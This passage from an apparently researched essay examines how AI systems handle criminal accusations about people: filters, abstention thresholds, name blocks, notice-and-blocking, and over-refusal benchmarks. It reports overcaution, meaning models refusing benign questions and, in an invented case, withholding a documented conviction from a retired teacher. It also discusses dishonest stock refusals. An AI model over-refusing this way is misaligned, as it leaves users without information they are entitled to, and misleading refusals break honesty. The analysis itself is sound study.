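With a filter, the developer can change the threshold for murder accusations in an afternoon, without retraining, and an auditor can see which claims the system removed and why. Moon notes that with an external threshold, raising the required confidence can never lead to more answers, because the software applies the rule the same way each time. Moon also trained a model on stated thresholds, but it didn't follow new ones reliably. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two did answer less as the threshold rose, but it failed the test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions often didn't match the rule it was trained on.

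Users also can't change a filter's threshold through their prompts. Riehl got an accusation from ChatGPT by asking again, but a filter would apply the same 99% threshold to the tenth request as to the first. If the model samples a new answer each time, though, a false claim could eventually score high enough to pass, so the system should keep a record of the accusations it has withheld.

The filter's main weakness is that it can only work with what the model wrote, so it can't supply a missing acquittal. It also requires extra processing for every answer. Goren and colleagues found that their pipeline took about as long as having the model reason more. A model trained to leave out such claims avoids most of that delay and can produce text that reads naturally without them. It can also be more efficient at a fixed penalty, as Mohamadi and colleagues found on mathematics.

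Some systems fall between the two. *Gaokerena* (2026), a family of Persian medical models, uses an "uncertainty head", a probe that estimates whether each claim is supported. Ordinary software could then apply the thresholds to these estimates.

The safest approach is probably to train the model to make fewer unsupported accusations and use a filter to remove those it still makes. The developer would have to recalibrate the filter after each round of training, because the remaining accusations would be the ones the model is most confident about, and a cutoff based on the old model's mistakes might not catch them.

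### Getting labelled accusations without harming anyone

All of this requires accusations labelled true or false, and collecting them could itself spread falsehoods about real people. For training a model to read sources, invented people are enough. A developer could write several sets of documents about the same invented accountant and ask the same question each time:

| What the documents contain | What the model should report |
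|---|---|
| A judgment against him | The conviction |
| A judgment and a later successful appeal | That the appeal court overturned the conviction |
| A judgment against a builder with the same name | No conviction |
| A report that he exposed the embezzlement | His role as whistleblower |
| A profile of his firm | No information about a conviction |

Because only the documents change, the model can't learn to guess from the name or the occupation.

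Testing whether a model's confidence is accurate when it answers from memory requires real people, not invented ones. A developer could ask consenting adults to check private drafts about themselves. Harmless facts structured like a conviction, such as a prize from a particular body in a particular year, could provide many more labels, but someone would have to test whether a model's confidence about prizes predicts its confidence about crimes. Nineteenth-century court archives could supply real convictions and acquittals of obscure people.

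Collecting enough accusations to calibrate a cutoff is difficult. If a model accuses someone in 1 of every 50 biographies, finding 299 accusations to check would take about 15,000 biographies. Questions that presuppose guilt would produce accusations much faster, but a cutoff calibrated on those might not hold for ordinary requests.

The developer should also avoid training the main model on sentences that pair a volunteer's name with a crime, even if they are labeled "false", since the model might retain the pairing without the label. An uncertainty head reduces this risk because the main model's weights don't change while the head is trained, so the main model can't learn to repeat the examples. The developer would still have to store the examples securely and delete them when a volunteer asks.

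## What is lost when a model says too little?

Any method that withholds false accusations will also withhold some true ones. A voter may not learn that a candidate took bribes, and a tenant may pay a deposit to a landlord who has defrauded others. A journalist may miss a lead. A victim deciding whether to report an abusive employer may look for earlier complaints and wrongly conclude that there were none.

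Suppose a court convicted Leonard Osgrave, an invented financial adviser, of stealing clients' savings in 2019. The judgment is public, and two local newspapers covered the trial. He is advising clients again, and a retired teacher asks a chatbot about him before handing over £40,000. The model, answering from memory, assigns the conviction a probability of 96%. At an error penalty (λ) of 99, stating the conviction would score 0.96 − 99 × 0.04, or −3, so the model replies that it has no reliable information, and the teacher hires him.

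The model applied Chow's rule correctly. If it were 96% sure of such a conviction for each of 100 advisers, 96 of them would have one and 4 would not. Abstaining would protect those 4 but leave the clients of the other 96 without a warning. Whether abstaining is better overall depends largely on how easily the clients could learn about the convictions some other way. If they couldn't, a developer might set the cost of abstaining (C) at 3 or more, and the rule would then favor stating the conviction.

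Now suppose the model searches, finds the judgment, confirms that it concerns this Osgrave, and still replies that it can't discuss anyone's criminal history. This is over-refusal, declining a request that the model could and should have answered. The teacher is no better off than before, and this time refusing doesn't protect an innocent person. She will probably never find out that the model had the judgment. A developer will therefore learn much less about over-refusal than about false accusations from public complaints, and has to test for over-refusal instead.

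### How often models refuse harmless questions

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models refuse safe questions. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill time at an airport, and 200 unsafe questions, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. Among the safe questions, 25 ask for facts about public figures and institutions and 25 ask about historical events. The table shows how often models refused outright.

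| Model | All 250 safe questions | Public figures and institutions | Historical events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 12% | 32% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut its outright refusals by more than half, so a few lines of text can cause a lot of over-refusal. With the prompt in place, Llama 2 refused to say where Rishi Sunak's office was, although Sunak was Britain's prime minister. Röttger and colleagues think the model gave too much weight to what the question asked for and too little to whom it was about. A model could make the same mistake with convictions by treating a minister's bribery trial as a private matter.

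OR-Bench, the test that Xu and colleagues used on Apertus, covers ten sensitive categories. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes how a second model sorts each reply into a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Both types of refusal count against the model being tested, which makes it harder to score well by evading questions.

Recent models do much better on the older over-refusal tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, August 2026) tested six commercial models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that few refusals remained on the classic over-refusal tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports very low rates on prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

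But a model with a low average refusal rate can still refuse very often on particular subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 benign biology prompts to several models five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 92% of the trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42%. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI. Some refusals result from a deliberate choice. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that the model's cybersecurity filters are more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5 because the company chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

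A developer worried about defamation could choose a similar margin for accusations, and the effect would barely show up in a general test. If 1% of the test's prompts asked about convictions, refusing all of them would raise a model's over-refusal rate by only one percentage point.

Models may already say too little when asked for negative opinions of institutions. Jordan wrote 60 questions asking which bank, airline or other institution deserved some criticism, and kept only questions that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 59% of them, Opus 5 answered 29% and the older Opus 4.8 answered under 4%. Some of the refusals may be reasonable, because the questions ask for an opinion without supplying evidence. Even so, whether users get an answer depends heavily on which model they ask.

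UtilityBench shows that more refusals don't necessarily make the remaining answers more reliable. The figures Lei and colleagues published are enough to calculate how often each model declined a question that had an answer.

| Model | Declined when it should | Declined although there was an answer | Right when it answered an answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 3% | 77% |
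| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 10% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 12% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92% | 23% | 80% |

Some of the refusals in the third column were sensible, because a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. But Gemini 3.6 Flash declined more than twice as many answerable questions as Gemini 3 Flash and was no more accurate on those it attempted. It was five points better at declining questions that have no answer, and its overall utility score was only 0.01 higher.

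### Questions about public figures

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) ran the largest relevant test of questions about public figures in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They analyzed 156,486 replies from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the replies were refusals, but the rate varied by model, language and person. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. Gemini with its default safety filters refused more often overall, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

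Noels and colleagues also checked whether models' descriptions of people silently left out serious international crimes, such as war crimes. They counted an omission when a model left out an accusation that at least 80% of the models made. In one group of developed countries, most models accused 310 figures of at least one crime, and GPT-4o omitted an accusation for 9% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, YandexGPT and the Chinese model Wenxiaoyan tended to omit more than other models, though they also wrote shorter answers.

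The method has no independent record of what each person did, so if a model correctly left out a popular falsehood, that would count as an omission. It also counts some "I don't know this person" replies as refusals, although they may be honest. The tested models date from 2024. Still, it is one of the few tests that would detect when a fluent, accurate biography leaves out the person's crimes.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that models explicitly refused otherwise identical requests at different rates depending on the political target. Models deflected or gave only qualified help instead of refusing in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so a test that counted only plain refusals in English would miss most of this behavior.

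There seems to be no published test of how often models withhold private people's documented convictions. The paired test described earlier, which includes people with real court judgments, would measure this.

### Blocking a name

The bluntest form of abstention is a filter that ends the conversation whenever a particular name appears. Around the start of December 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that typing the name anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat, even in the middle of a conversation about something else. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

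Hood is the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal. Turley, a law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. Zittrain, another law professor, had made no complaint and didn't know why his name was on the list. The programmer Willison (2024) pointed out that the blocks affected only the ChatGPT apps. Businesses using OpenAI's models through its programming interface could still get answers about all six names, so the filter didn't stop false claims there.

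According to ZME Science, OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the name worked again within days. By then, users had decided that the block must protect David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to a banking family that is a frequent target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. He denied asking for the block. Techdirt suggested a different man, a theater historian named David Mayer who had once been confused, on terrorist watch lists, with a militant using that name. Nobody established that either man was connected to the block.

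The block also meant that other people named David Mayer couldn't ask ChatGPT to edit a job application with their name at the top. If 200 people share a name and one of them has complained about a false accusation, a name block protects that person and inconveniences the other 199. It also hides true information about all of them, including any who committed a crime. After the fix, ChatGPT gave Entrepreneur a much better reply, explaining that the name could refer to several people and asking which one the user meant.

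Blocking a name may also draw attention to the person it is meant to protect. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* quotes a user who concluded that ChatGPT would protect people with the means to demand it. Techdirt criticizes name blocks as a cheap way to placate people who threaten to sue.

### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

A more selective approach is to block the false accusation but not the person's name. Volokh proposes this in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. Someone who discovers a false accusation notifies the company and explains how to verify that it is false, for instance by pointing out that a quotation doesn't appear in the newspaper the model cited. The company adds the assertion to a table, and a separate program checks the model's answers against the table and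 removes any match before the user sees it. The company doesn't have to retrain the model.

Under American law, ignoring such a notice could count as actual malice. Volokh compares the company's position to a reporter's. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton*, the Supreme Court held that a newspaper could be liable partly because nobody there had listened to tapes that supported the plaintiff's account. Bookstores can also become liable once they know a particular book is libelous.

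Volokh accepts that the filter would sometimes block harmless mentions and miss reworded accusations. He thinks a company that took reasonable steps should not be liable for knowing falsehood even if some versions of an accusation got through. He isn't worried about users who deliberately trick the filter, since few would bother and they would probably realize that the result was unreliable. Rewording by the model itself, as in the German cases, is a harder problem.

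Powerful people could also use notices to suppress true reports. Volokh tries to prevent this by limiting the duty to claims without a real source. He doesn't think a company should have to investigate when its model accurately reports what a credible source alleges and the subject disputes it.

That limit may be hard to apply. Suppose a court convicted Ambrose Kettlewick, an invented property developer, of bribing planning officials in 2004. The only newspaper that covered the trial has since closed, and its archive is not online. Kettlewick's lawyers tell an AI company that no source supports the claim. The company searches the web, finds nothing and blocks the claim, even though it is true.

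Even when a source exists, the company has little reason to look for it. If properly checking a notice costs $600 in staff time and ignoring a valid one costs an expected $5,000 in legal costs, blocking the statement without checking is by far the cheapest response. Kettlewick can afford to send a notice about every unfavorable statement, but private people rarely learn that they have been falsely accused.

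A few rules would make such abuse harder. A notice should identify a specific statement, and the block should lift automatically when the system retrieves a court record or credible report about the right person. This would also cover someone who was innocent when the company added the block but was convicted later. Journalists and former victims should be able to submit sources that the company missed, and knowingly false notices should carry a penalty. The company would also need to keep the table secure, because it is a list of accusations against named people.

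### Unequal effects

Abstention can improve a system's average accuracy while some groups benefit less or not at all. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five image and text datasets in which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may be untreated and most in need of a diagnosis.

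On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved much less or even became less accurate. In a task comparing pairs of sentences, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. In a task identifying hair color in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

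Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with damaging claims, so applying it to them is an inference. People with common names are the most obvious group at risk. A model that finds a real conviction under the right name appears to have strong evidence, so it may be highly confident even when it has the wrong person. The invented figures below show how a single threshold could then affect 1,000 possible accusations in each group.

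| | Distinctive names | Common names |
|---|---|---|
| True before abstention | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |
| Stated after abstention | 800 | 300 |
| False accusations stated | 8 (1%) | 45 (15%) |
| True accusations withheld | 108 | 545 |

Across both groups, the share of false accusations falls from 15% to about 5%, but the gap in accuracy between the groups grows from 10 percentage points to 14. People with common names now receive most of the remaining false accusations, and the model usually abstains when someone checks these people for real misconduct.

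People with little coverage could be affected in a similar way, since a model may guess confidently when a name is familiar but it has few facts about the person. Small languages probably add to the problem. If newspapers reported a minister's conviction only in Slovenian, a model might withhold it while reporting an equally well-documented conviction of a British minister. Slovenian voters would then get less protection from corrupt politicians. The Apertus results in Serbian suggest that innocent people might also get less protection from the model.

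Jones and colleagues got much better results by training models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. Abstention then helped every group. This method required knowing each training example's group. For claims about people, a developer could estimate the group from statistics on how many people share a name. A higher confidence threshold for common names would reduce false accusations but make the model abstain more often. Better access to local court records and better matching of those records to people could reduce both problems.

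### What a refusal can reveal

If a model declines only when it has an accusation to make, its refusal suggests that there is one. Suppose 3% of accountants have a conviction, and a filter replaces any draft containing an accusation with "I can't discuss this person." The model drafts an accusation for 90% of the accountants with a conviction and 5% of those without one. Among 1,000 accountants, it refuses to discuss 27 with a conviction and about 49 without one. A client who understands the filter can infer from a refusal that the probability of a conviction is 36% rather than 3%. The filter removes the details of the accusation, but the client still has reason to suspect everyone the model refuses to discuss, nearly two thirds of whom have no conviction.

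The usual answer is the uniform reply suggested earlier, which the model would also give when it has blocked a claim. American government agencies similarly neither confirm nor deny that certain records exist.

Keeping the wording of refusals the same may be getting harder. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 of GPT-4o's bare refusals and found that 72% were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. Reasons are usually helpful, but "I don't repeat unproven allegations about him" reveals that there are allegations. An error message or an unusually long pause could reveal the same thing.

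The standard reply also becomes reassuring if the model reports the convictions it can document. Suppose it correctly reports 60% of real convictions and gives the standard reply about everybody else. After that reply, the probability that an accountant has a conviction falls from 3% to about 1.2%. A client could reasonably take some comfort from this, but Osgrave's clients would get the same reply only because the model lacked information about Osgrave.

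A standard reply can also be dishonest. "I have no reliable information" is false if the model has found a court judgment and a rule prevents it from saying so. Users may object strongly when they learn that a developer limits answers without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the immediate outcry when Anthropic disclosed a plan to subtly worsen Claude Fable 5's answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing competing frontier models. For accusations, the model would do better to state its policy: "I report criminal convictions only when I can show you a court record or a reliable news report." That reply is honest and makes no claim about the particular person, provided the model does report a conviction when it finds such a source.

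### How far pointers and partial answers help

A defender of abstention could say that the chatbot doesn't need to accuse Osgrave, only to tell the teacher where to look. This is a good reply when a reliable source exists. Financial advisers often appear in public registers that list disciplinary action, and a link to the right register is safer than an accusation from memory. The model should provide the link whenever someone asks about an adviser, so that the link itself doesn't hint at misconduct.

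The benefit depends on how many people follow the link. Suppose 20 people a year would hire Osgrave after an uninformative reply. If half of them check the register, 10 avoid him and the other 10 still lose their savings. Someone investing £40,000 has more reason to check than a patient who can easily pick another doctor, so the share who check might be higher, but this would have to be measured. A journalist loses least, because they will probably follow the link anyway.

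Links help much less when court records are closed to the public or when there is no register, as is often the case for landlords. They also fail when the misconduct never reached a court. Someone who wants to know whether an employer has harassed other people may find evidence only in newspaper investigations. The model should then retrieve the reports, say who made the allegations and include the employer's response. If it sends the person to a court database, an empty search result could make an employer with many accusers look innocent.

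Partial answers carry a similar risk. A profile that gives Osgrave's qualifications and the history of his firm but omits his conviction may do more harm than a refusal, because it looks complete. A standard note that profiles don't cover legal or disciplinary history would reduce that risk without singling anyone out, if it appeared on every profile. But if the model has already found the judgment and matched it to Osgrave, the note is a poor substitute for telling the teacher about his conviction.
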